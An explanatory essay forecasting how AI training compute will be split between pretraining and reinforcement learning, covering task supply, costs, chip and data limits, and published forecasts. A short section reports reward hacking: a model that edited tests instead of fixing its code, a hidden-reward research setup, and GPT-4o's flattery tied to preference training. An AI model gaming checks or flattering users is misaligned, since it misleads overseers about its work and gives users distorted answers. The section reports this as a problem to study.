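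Larger groups of attempts find more of the rare successes but take more compute. DeepSeek discarded synthetic tasks that its model failed 100 times in a row. A task with a true success rate of 1% passes this filter about 63% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes about 10% of the time. Some of the discarded tasks would have been useful later for training a stronger model.

Patel and Kourabi report that the developers of the Qwen models used fewer than 4,000 questions for one stage of RL. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still being solvable by it, and the set had to cover many subjects. Finding these questions meant filtering a much larger set and running the model on it repeatedly, which can take a lot of compute.

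### How models exploit the checks

A task can also do harm if its check rewards the wrong thing. In an early robotics experiment, researchers rewarded a robot arm for raising the underside of a red block, hoping it would stack the block on a blue one. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Patel and Kourabi cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code. Anthropic reduced the problem in its next generation of models with better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring during training.

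The company Prime Intellect built a simple setting for studying this. It asks a model to follow visible rules, such as writing exactly five sentences, and secretly also rewards a hidden word:

reward = (1 − *w*) × visible score + *w* × hidden score.

Suppose *w* is 0.3. A perfect answer without the word scores 0.70. An answer that meets only 60% of the visible requirements but includes the word scores 0.72, so RL would favor the worse answer. Real environments contain mistakes like this, and designers often notice them only after a model exploits them.

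Practice tasks are hard to mass-produce. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier labs, newer labs and companies that build environments. The interviewees named cheating by models as a top concern and said it was hard to make more tasks without losing quality. Making 25 times as many tasks adds much less than 25 times the value if a larger share of them have faulty checks.

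### How many tasks a large RL run needs

The cost formulas allow a rough calculation. RL takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token and pretraining takes 6. With the same model in both stages, the parameters cancel:

RL-to-pretraining ratio ≈ (4/3) × RL tokens / pretraining tokens.

Suppose a developer goes through its tasks 25 times, the most repetition that Tan and colleagues found harmless in mathematics, with 16 attempts at each task every time and 100,000 tokens per attempt. Each task then supplies 40 million RL tokens, and 85,000 tasks supply 3.4 trillion.

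| Pretraining run | Pretraining tokens | Ratio with 85,000 tasks | Tasks needed for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 14.8 trillion | 31% | 280,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, usual rule | 58 trillion | 8% | 1.1 million |
| 10²⁸ FLOP, usual rule | 183 trillion | 2.5% | 3.4 million |

For a model of V3's size, the 4,417 general tasks alone would support a ratio of less than 2%. Having 25 times as many tasks would support a ratio of about 40%.

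Rollout length affects these numbers most. At a million tokens per attempt, a developer needs only a tenth as many tasks to use the same compute, so longer tasks could relieve a shortage. But they are harder to build, and the model gets only a tenth as many scored attempts.

### What the tasks cost

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay a lot for each task, because saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense if it then wastes $2,400 of compute. That figure assumes five training runs that each make 64 attempts at the task. At 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, each run costs $480 per task.

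Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from this conclusion. It also took its figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but the revised DeepSeek-R1 paper reports 16 for R1-Zero. With 16 attempts, the lifetime figure falls to $600. A developer running its own chips also probably pays less than $15 per million tokens. The basic point still holds because both amounts are large enough to justify careful work on each task.

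Estimates of Anthropic's spending on environments differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and projected that this would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Both figures could be right, because the first describes a discussion and the second covers only some kinds of environments. If a task cost as much as the compute it uses, $1 billion would buy about 420,000 tasks at $2,400 each or 1.7 million at $600. For the largest developers, then, cost alone probably doesn't rule out an equal split at 10²⁷ FLOP, though finding enough people who can write good tasks might be harder.

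### Work without a cheap or quick check

Most of the tasks described so far have answers that a program can check. For essays, business strategy or medical advice, developers can instead list what a good answer should contain (a rubric) and have a model grade answers against it. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 this way on general requests, with a separate rubric for each. For a health benchmark, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the rubrics.

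Grading with rubrics extends RL to many more fields, but the rubrics take experts' time and the grading takes compute. The reward is also less reliable. Patel and Kourabi attribute GPT-4o's excessive flattery during a period in 2025 partly to RL on users' preferences. Barber and Denain report fast growth in a middle category of office tasks, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, where a program can check at least part of the result.

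Other tasks have clear results that take a long time to arrive. RL updates happen in sequence, so the delays add up. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates. If each had waited for one 93-minute software rollout, the median length at Microsoft AI, the run would have taken almost two years. Developers avoid this by using fewer updates and letting the model learn from slightly outdated attempts while new ones are under way.

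Those methods can't help much with a task that takes three months, such as testing whether a treatment works or a marketing plan pays off. A developer could run a million such trials at once and learn a lot from each round, but it could fit only four consecutive rounds into a year, however many chips it had. Simulations help only where someone already understands the process well enough to simulate it.

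### Could data shortages stop progress?

The research organization Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). There may be too little of the same data (quantity), too few good examples of the same skills (quality), or no data on some skills (coverage). Forethought concludes that shortages will slow AI progress at several points but probably won't stop it.

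Forethought thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of text are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that RL made up for this in 2025. It sees the next problem as gaps in what the data covers, since there is a lot of code to learn from but little record of how good researchers choose what to work on. If skills learned by RL continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to build tasks for nearly every part of AI research before they can automate it, which could cause a significant delay.

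Forethought then considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research themselves and improve AI software faster and faster without many more chips. It expects two further slowdowns in this scenario. The first comes when training data reaches the level of the best human work. Until then, developers can pay experts for demonstrations or build environments from existing software. After that, AI systems have to create better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time. The second comes when AI systems invent new techniques. Today's models understand current methods because they were trained on millions of human-written explanations and programs. No such material exists yet for a newly invented method, and a handful of AI-written papers would not make up for that.

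Forethought doubts that either data problem would stop the acceleration, because each makes every later step harder by about the same amount. Suppose each round of improvement takes 80% as long as the one before. If data problems make every round 50% longer, that ratio stays the same. But this assumes a constant slowdown. If data problems multiplied the length of each round by a factor that grew by 25% every round, there would be no acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a one-time increase in difficulty, such as better learning methods that eventually remove the dependence on human explanations, but it has no measurements of how the difficulty changes above human level. It would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

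The last obstacle is that AI companies lack data on most jobs in the wider economy. Forethought expects AI-led research to produce learning methods at least as efficient as a person's, so that learning a job would no longer take millions of examples. A thousand people in each occupation could then record their work for four months, which would supply about 300 years of experience per occupation. Forethought points out that AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, even though skill at chess doesn't transfer to Go.

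This step is the most speculative. Forethought says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to, and it relies on several possible routes to a breakthrough rather than a demonstrated one. Companies may also refuse to hand over records that give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought answers that an AI company could train a private model for each of them, and that few companies in competitive industries could refuse for long. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in those industries within a year of the explosion.

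If Forethought is right about learning methods, the compute split could shift away from RL even as experience became the main source of new skills. A model that learned a job from as few attempts as a person does would need far fewer rollouts, so RL compute could fall.

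## Forecasts of the future split

Hardly anyone has published a forecast of RL's share of training compute in, say, 2030. Most forecasts answer part of the question, such as when RL compute will catch up with pretraining, how fast total compute can grow, or which resource will run out first. Forecasters use four methods.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending growth trends | RL's present size, growth of RL and of total compute | The date when RL catches up | The trend has to break at about that date |
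| Solving for the best split | Measured returns to each stage | The share that gives the best score for a budget | The measurements come from small models or a few charts |
| Working back from supply limits | Money, chips, text, tasks | The most compute a stage could use | Developers may choose to use far less |
| Expert judgment | Experience with unpublished models | Usually a direction | Seldom a number or date that anyone can check |

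### When RL would catch up

In May 2025, Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, calculated that RL compute would reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026 if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months. OpenAI had increased RL compute about tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. Once RL compute reached that scale, its growth would have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

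The date follows from the size of the gap and the speed at which it closes. Let *r₀* be the RL-to-pretraining ratio at the start, and measure growth in tenfold increases per month. Then

months to parity = log₁₀(1/*r₀*) / (RL growth − pretraining growth).

If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it gains 0.25 orders of magnitude per month. Pretraining compute, growing fourfold a year, gains 0.05, so the gap closes by 0.20 per month. If RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it is two orders of magnitude behind and catches up in ten months. The table shows how long this takes for other starting ratios and RL growth rates, with pretraining compute still growing fourfold a year.

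| Starting ratio | RL grows tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 months | 3.5 months | 4.7 months |
| 1% | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 0.2% | 10 months | 14 months | 18 months |

The forecast started from an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's RL and compared it with the largest training runs, at just over 10²⁶ FLOP. This gap of about 170-fold would close in 11 months, or by the end of 2025. The R1 estimate was about a hundred times too high, but correcting it delays the date by only ten months, to the autumn of 2026. The delay is small relative to the error because the date depends on the logarithm of the gap.

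Compute growth might also stall sooner. Developers might not find enough varied problems, RL might not work well outside mathematics and coding, and the side experiments needed to make a large run work might use more compute than the run itself. But if better data and algorithms have produced most of the gains so far, models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slows.

### Checking the forecast

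The predicted date looks roughly right for the companies that have disclosed anything. xAI described Grok 4's RL as "pretraining scale" two months after You's article, and by March 2026 Cursor had reported using more compute for post-training than for pretraining. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published their splits, so outsiders cannot tell whether or when their largest models reached the crossover.

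The predicted growth rate did not hold everywhere. At tenfold every four months, DeepSeek's RL compute would have grown more than 500-fold between R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 in December, to about 80 million chip-hours, or some 30 times what V3's pretraining took. DeepSeek described the actual RL budget as "more than 10%" of pretraining, so it was probably far smaller.

Estimates for whole companies also suggest slower growth. Lambert reproduces SemiAnalysis figures in which post-training and RL rise from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections, and company-wide figures don't show how compute is split for any one model.

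They do allow a rough calculation of growth. OpenAI's computing power about quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If the two companies' combined compute grew at that pace for the whole period, it grew about 45-fold. Post-training and RL compute would then have grown about 500-fold, which is tenfold every year instead of every four months. Pretraining compute would have grown nearly fivefold even though its share fell by nine-tenths, so pretraining runs could still have become larger.

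Josh You's other premise, fourfold growth in total training compute, is harder to check because a company's compute and its individual training runs can grow at different rates. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending grew threefold a year. Since chips also get cheaper, computing power should have grown faster than spending.

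The evidence on single training runs is mixed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The largest runs had already passed that level in early 2025. By contrast, the New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is close to what fourfold growth would produce. So the premise may hold for the industry's largest run but not for the typical leading model. RL also reaches its ceiling sooner in a model with less total training compute.

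### Why the trend doesn't give the later share

Once RL reaches half of a training run's compute, its old growth rate of tenfold every four months has to end almost immediately. RL's share can then at most double, which would leave nothing for pretraining. If RL kept growing at that rate while total compute grew fourfold a year, its share would double in about six weeks.

Once RL's share of training compute levels off, RL compute grows fourfold a year, whether that share is 25%, 50% or 90%. The earlier trend is consistent with all three shares. It would look the same whether RL gave excellent returns at any scale or developers were only making up for years of neglecting RL and would stop soon after it matched pretraining. These cases differ in how the returns to RL compare with the returns to pretraining once both use large amounts of compute.

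With Ord's exchange rate, the best-split formula keeps RL's share at 25% however large the budget. In the chess experiments, RL's best share rose by 8 percentage points over a 60-fold increase in compute, which takes three years at fourfold growth a year. If the same trend applied to language models, which nobody has shown, the best share would rise by less than three percentage points a year.

That is far slower than the changes developers have reported. If the scaling-law estimates are roughly right, the jump from almost no RL to parity was mostly a correction, and some developers have overshot. But the estimates come from one exam and one board game, and may understate how much RL helps with long tasks that use tools.

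### Working back from money, chips and text

Vladimir Nesov, an independent forecaster who writes on the forum LessWrong, starts from what companies can afford. In a 2025 note in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov compared the systems used to train successive generations of models. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, on systems that cost $4–5 billion to build. A system planned for 2026 would cost $22–35 billion and could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

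Each two-year step multiplied compute by about 14 and cost by about 6. Continuing at that pace would require a $150 billion system in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and a $900 billion one in 2030. Unless AI had become a huge commercial success by then, spending would stop growing. Compute would then grow only as fast as chips and data centers get cheaper, about 2.2-fold every two years. At that rate, matching the roughly 2,700-fold increase over the six years from 2022 to 2028 would take 20 years.

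Nesov expected natural text to run short at about the same time and doubted that RL would make up for the shortage. No public evidence then showed that RL gave useful gains beyond a modest amount of training, and Yue's pass@k results suggested that the base model might limit what RL could do. Nesov later concluded that RL could train deep skills, though only in the fields where developers applied it, because models no larger than DeepSeek-V3 had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

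The compute projections also changed. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Nesov estimates the largest pretraining run each year from the electrical power of the chips a company controls, assuming each run lasts three months at 40% utilization. The last column shows how much more data the best training run would need than the 200 trillion tokens Nesov assumes exist, perhaps half of them text.

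| Year of model | Pretraining FLOP | Power for pretraining, out of company total | Data wanted, relative to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.3 of 1–2 gigawatts | enough |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1 of 3–4 gigawatts | 1.75 times |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 of 10 gigawatts | 4.5 times |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 5 of 17 gigawatts | 8.5 times |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 of 28 gigawatts | 10 times |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 11 of 40 gigawatts | 15 times |

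The 2026 figure is a third of the one in the older note. Nesov now expects pretraining compute to grow from there by about fourfold a year until 2029, then about 1.7-fold a year, so the slowdown comes later than Nesov first thought. One reason is that Nvidia designed its newest chips to be especially fast at 8-bit arithmetic, which Nesov now expects even the largest models to use in pretraining. Another is that Nesov now expects a leading AI company to control 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

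The data shortage would make models larger. Nesov splits each shortfall between repeating the data and adding parameters, so the 2031 model trains on its data about four times and has about four times as many active parameters as it would with unlimited data. Nesov expects the gain in ability from the 2028 model to the 2031 model to be about 1.5 times smaller than the gain from 2026 to 2028.

The weak point in Nesov's forecast of the split is that it assumes pretraining's share of compute instead of deriving it. It assumes that pretraining uses roughly a quarter to a third of a company's chips for three months, which is 6–8% of the company's compute over a year if total compute stays constant. This happens to match SemiAnalysis's figure of 7% for the end of 2026. But Nesov's figures describe the largest run a company could carry out, and Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models suggests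 that most releases involve much smaller runs.

The projection also shows that an equal split would be hard to reach for the largest models. If RL runs at 10% utilization, it needs four times as many chip-hours as pretraining to do the same amount of computation. If pretraining used a quarter of the company's chips for three months, matching it with RL would take all of the chips for three months, or half of them for six. The company also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. At 20% utilization, RL would need half as many chip-hours. I still expect the largest base models to have lower RL shares in FLOP than smaller ones from the same company, at least at first.

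A slowdown in funding affects both pretraining and RL, so it is not by itself a reason to change the split. The text shortage favors RL because it lowers the return to pretraining. Slower growth in compute might also help RL, because practice tasks accumulate, and the people and models that build them have a better chance of keeping up if compute grows less than twofold a year.

### Greenblatt's estimates and the steady trend

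Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, expected somewhat slower growth than You. In mid-2025 Greenblatt guessed that training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year, down from a recent trend of 4.5-fold. Greenblatt also guessed that o3's RL had taken about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies already had enough chips to do about 30 times more RL. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would reach that limit in six months. The fast growth would then end around the turn of 2026, close to You's date, though Greenblatt started from a different guess about RL's size.

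Greenblatt thought a shortage of useful environments was holding RL back. Some people concluded from this that good tasks would bring a sudden jump, since RL had so far run on poor ones. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues instead that companies had been improving their environments all along, that those improvements had already contributed to the existing trend, and that further ones would be needed just to stay on it.

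Greenblatt expects companies to increase their effort on RL by moving resources from other work that was nearly as valuable, so the net gain is smaller than the gain from RL alone. This matters for predicting the split because forecasters who add a fast RL trend to an unchanged pretraining trend count the same chips and engineers twice.

Greenblatt allows for exceptions if companies have so far gotten little value from good environments, or if a breakthrough lets models build their own. But models would first help people build mediocre environments, and Greenblatt sees no reason to expect a sharp threshold. A gradual change would relax the limit on tasks over several years and let RL's share rise without a jump.

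### Longer tasks and Cotra's horizon

Trend forecasts treat RL compute as something developers choose to increase. Longer tasks could force an increase. An older forecasting method makes this explicit. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report on how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. In simplified form, its central calculation was

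training compute = compute per second of thinking × seconds per unit of feedback × units of feedback.

Cotra called the middle term the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to work, on average, before training can detect whether a change made it better or worse. The horizon is one token for next-token prediction, and a month if the only feedback is whether a month-long project succeeded. The number of units of feedback grew with the size of the model.

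Cotra didn't know which horizon was right and tried three ranges, measured in the model's own thinking time: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. The horizons in each range are a thousand times longer than those in the one before, so each step up multiplied the compute by a thousand. The uncertainty about the horizon alone was larger than the increase in training compute from GPT-4 to the largest models of 2026.

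The method gives absurdly large totals when applied directly to a current model. Nesov estimates that a 2026 model has 1.3 trillion active parameters. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining takes 26 trillion predictions and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the model needed 26 trillion pieces of feedback that each took a million tokens to obtain, training would take about 3 × 10³² FLOP.

Pretraining has made most of that unnecessary. R1-Zero started from a capable base model and needed only 5.3 million scored attempts. But a longer horizon still multiplies the compute those attempts need. The table holds the 2026 model's attempts at 5.3 million, as in the earlier calculation for V3. Tokens per attempt grow in proportion to the time a person would take on the task, starting from Ord's guess of a million for an hour and a half. The last column compares RL compute with Nesov's 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for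 pretraining.

| Time a person would take | Tokens per attempt | RL compute, FLOP | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 1 million | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 4% |
| 1 working day | 5.3 million | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 18% |
| 1 working month | 107 million | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 82% |
| 1 working year | 1.3 billion | 7.3 × 10²⁸ | 98% |

These figures are illustrative, and the number of attempts is the weakest assumption. A better base model might need far fewer attempts, while training for a wide range of jobs might need many more. For any given number of attempts, training on month-long tasks takes 20 times as much compute as training on day-long tasks.

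Greenblatt estimated that the compute for training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. If a task were 100 times longer and needed the same number of attempts, the compute would cost 100 times as much, or $1,000 to $100,000.

Checks during a task would shorten the horizon. If each day of work ended with a reliable check, and 5.3 million such checks were enough, training on month-long projects would take no more compute than training on day-long tasks. The model might also learn planning and self-correction on short tasks and use them on long ones. Cotra's method does not determine how much either shortcut will reduce the compute needed, and this is probably the largest uncertainty in RL's future share.

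Growth in task length could also raise RL's share of training compute. At METR's 2025 pace, rollouts would become 3.3 times as long each year. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, the usual scaling rule would double the number of parameters annually. Keeping the number of scored attempts constant would then require 6.6 times as much RL compute each year, and RL's share would rise from 25% to about 60% in three years. A developer that kept RL's share at 25% would have to give its models fewer attempts or find more feedback within each task.

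### What researchers expected in 2026

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel described the leading labs as "laser focused" on scaling RL compute, though the labs were still improving pretraining. By July, analysts at SemiAnalysis considered RL the most important scaling law, according to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese summary of their discussion. They expected the labs' combined data budgets to pass $10 billion that year and said that a single high-quality software task could sell for more than $10,000. At that price, $10 billion would buy up to a million tasks, about as many as the earlier calculation required for an equal split at 10²⁷ FLOP. However, the labs would divide those tasks among themselves, and some of the money goes to other data.

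This is good evidence of where money was going in 2026 but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because companies would also spend heavily on RL during a temporary catch-up.

That September, Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) featured three researchers: John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the infrastructure company Baseten. According to 张's Chinese summary of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, they tried to explain why RL had worked better than most of the field had expected a year earlier. Millidge said that RL already generalizes in practice.

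Millidge said that mid-training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning text brings a model about 80% of the way to its final state after RL. If so, next-token training produces much of the improvement that people attribute to RL, and a developer could get further gains by shifting compute toward mid-training. RL's share of compute would then fall, although the synthetic text itself comes from models' attempts.

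O'Neill mentioned "horizon generalization", in which training on tasks of one length carries over to tasks of other lengths. If the effect is strong, it removes much of Cotra's factor, which is a main reason to expect RL's share to keep rising. O'Neill also observed that RL changes a model's parameters very little. That protects what the model already knows but limits how much new knowledge RL can add.

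Millidge expects developers to keep pretraining new base models, for the related reason that a model trained indefinitely on one base eventually stops improving. The three expected new models to arrive more and more often, eventually every day or every hour. At that rate, developers would presumably update existing models rather than repeat all of pretraining, and the two stages would be hard to tell apart.

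Few people have predicted that pretraining's share of compute will rise again, and no researcher at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google seems to have done so publicly. Among developers, Moonshot has come closest, by calling for more pretraining of open models. Nesov thinks RL's rapid growth relative to pretraining was a one-time gain that had mostly run out by the end of 2025, while new data centers will keep making larger base models possible.

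RL's share could also go up and down instead of settling. In the earlier example of three models built on one base, it rises from 17% to 33% to 50%. If the developer then pretrains a new base with ten times the compute and gives it twice as much RL as the last model had, the share falls back to 17%. Someone extrapolating from the first three models would have forecast a share well above 50%.

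## What the split means for the size of training runs

RL's share of a training run determines how much larger the whole run is than its pretraining. If *P* is pretraining compute and *s* is the RL share, then

total = *P* / (1 − *s*).

At a 25% share, total compute is 1.33 times the pretraining compute. At 50% it is twice as much, and at 85%, the upper limit for Composer 2.5, it is 6.7 times as much. The total grows faster at high shares, so raising the share from 85% to 90% increases it from 6.7 to 10 times the pretraining compute.

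A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to shrink pretraining to give RL a larger share. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of any model in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. That figure should include RL, because the database counts pretraining and fine-tuning together, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. OpenAI hasn't published the split. Pretraining would be about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP if RL's share were 25%, and 1.4 × 10²⁶ if it were 85%.

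### Why ten times more RL stops being cheap

Ten times more RL has a very different price depending on how much RL there was before. With an RL-to-pretraining ratio of *r*, it multiplies the total by

(1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*).

Ord works through two cases. If o1's total was 1.01 times its pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL raised o3's total to only 1.1 times pretraining compute. If RL compute starts out equal to pretraining compute, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The table adds two more starting points. Its last column shows how long each increase in total compute would take at fivefold growth a year, the average rate since 2020 for leading language models in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

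| Ratio before | Total before, relative to pretraining | Total after | Increase in total | Equivalent growth time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times | 4.5 months |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times | 13 months |
| 570%, at most Composer 2.5's | 6.7 | 58 | 8.7 times | 16 months |

A developer could wait thirteen months, but its pretraining compute would have to stay flat the whole time. If it kept an equal split instead, it would have 5.5 times as much of both. Under the simple formula for the best split, with Ord's exchange rate, this balanced growth would raise the score about three times as much as putting all the growth into RL. Even if the same proportional increase in RL or pretraining were equally valuable, balanced growth would still raise the score about 50% more.

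Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by about 500,000, which Ord rounds to a million. For Grok 4, Ord says this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data center with five data centers of the same size, then running them on five years of the world's electricity production.

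### How large the total can get

The largest training runs will reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 if past growth continues, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. The chips and buildings for such a run would cost around $200 billion. Training GPT-6 Astra took about a hundredth of that compute, so reaching 10²⁹ FLOP in four years would require growth of 3.2-fold a year, which is slower than the recent trend.

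The next table divides a 10²⁹ FLOP run in three ways and applies the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter to the pretraining part.

| RL share | Pretraining, FLOP | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | 500 trillion tokens |
| 50% | 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion tokens |
| 85% | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 220 trillion tokens |

Only the last row fits within Epoch AI's central estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the effective stock of public human text. A developer that used exactly that stock would pretrain with 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and if the rest of its training compute went into RL, RL's share would be 73%. This calculation illustrates what a text limit could do, but doesn't account for whether that much RL would be worth buying. The stock estimate is also very uncertain, and Epoch AI expects images, video, audio and synthetic data to add a lot to the stock.

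Chips set a looser limit for now. Epoch AI estimated that a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it is under way. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the installed stock grew at that rate and training runs grew fivefold a year, one run's share would double every year and reach 80% in 2030. If training runs grew 3.2-fold a year instead, the share would reach only about 9%. Chip supply therefore looks sufficient for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, but not for fivefold annual growth until 2030 unless chip production speeds up a great deal.

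Individual companies could run out of room to grow at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In its illustrative scenario, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

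While its compute is growing this fast, a developer can add RL and still enlarge pretraining. Once growth slows, it has to take compute for more RL from pretraining, research or serving customers.

### Competition from users and research

Large developers used 60–80% of their compute to serve customers in figures Epoch AI collected, but the share varies by company. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving and research, including training. Most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

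In 2025 Epoch AI expected compute for training and compute for serving to keep growing together, each by 4–5x a year, because a developer can trade one for the other. Heavy use of a model is therefore a reason to train it more. Suppose ten times more training lets a model do the same work with a tenth of the serving compute. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving could then use 10 for each and serve its users equally well, with 20 units in total instead of 101.

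Newer evidence suggests that compute will be scarcer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to generate text with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows roughly tenfold. The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. If it is roughly right, rollouts will compete with paying customers for the same chips, and each rollout will cost more in lost revenue.

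Better hardware for generation, however, can narrow the gap between RL's share of chip-hours and its share of FLOP. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If rollouts benefit as much as ordinary use does, a given amount of computing power now generates about 1.8 times as many of them as it did a year earlier.

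Most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that companies never release. Final training runs took 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai, according to Denain and Wu.

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, it would be about 12%. All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less fully.

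We can use these percentages to estimate how a high RL share would affect a research budget. Suppose the budget is 100 units and a final pretraining run uses 10 of them. As before, we assume 25% utilization for pretraining and 10% for RL, so each RL FLOP uses 2.5 times as much of the budget as a pretraining FLOP.

| RL share of FLOP | Cost of pretraining | Cost of RL | Total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
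| 25% | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| 85% | 10 | 142 | 152 |

The company could manage an equal split by giving up about a quarter of its other research, but it doesn't have enough compute to give learning from experience an 85% share on a base model of that size. With 35 units available, it could reach 85% only on a base model that took less than a quarter as much pretraining. Cursor was in a similar position, with a fairly small base model that someone else had already pretrained.

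### Where the chips can be

In pretraining, thousands of chips work on the same update and have to exchange results before starting the next one. This requires very fast connections, so developers usually put the chips in one place. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 25% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, it could do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two months.

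Rollouts don't depend on each other, so chips in different cities can generate them with only occasional contact. In Sequoia Capital's podcast, Cassano of Cursor and Dzhulgakov of Fireworks describe how they did this for Composer 2. The run used four clusters. One did all the learning, and smaller ones far away generated rollouts. Cursor also borrowed chips that normally served its previous model, at hours when few people were using it. Dzhulgakov points out that the chips generating rollouts can differ in type and generation, and that finding one cluster twice as large would have been much harder than finding several small ones.

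The difficulty is keeping distant copies of the model up to date. Composer 2's parameters take up about a terabyte, and the learning cluster produced a new version every 5 to 15 minutes. Sending a terabyte in one minute would require a connection of about 130 gigabits per second. But a single RL update leaves many parameters unchanged, so Cursor and Fireworks sent only the differences, which were about 20 times smaller than the full model. The transfer usually took less than a minute, and generation stopped for about 30 seconds while the new version loaded.

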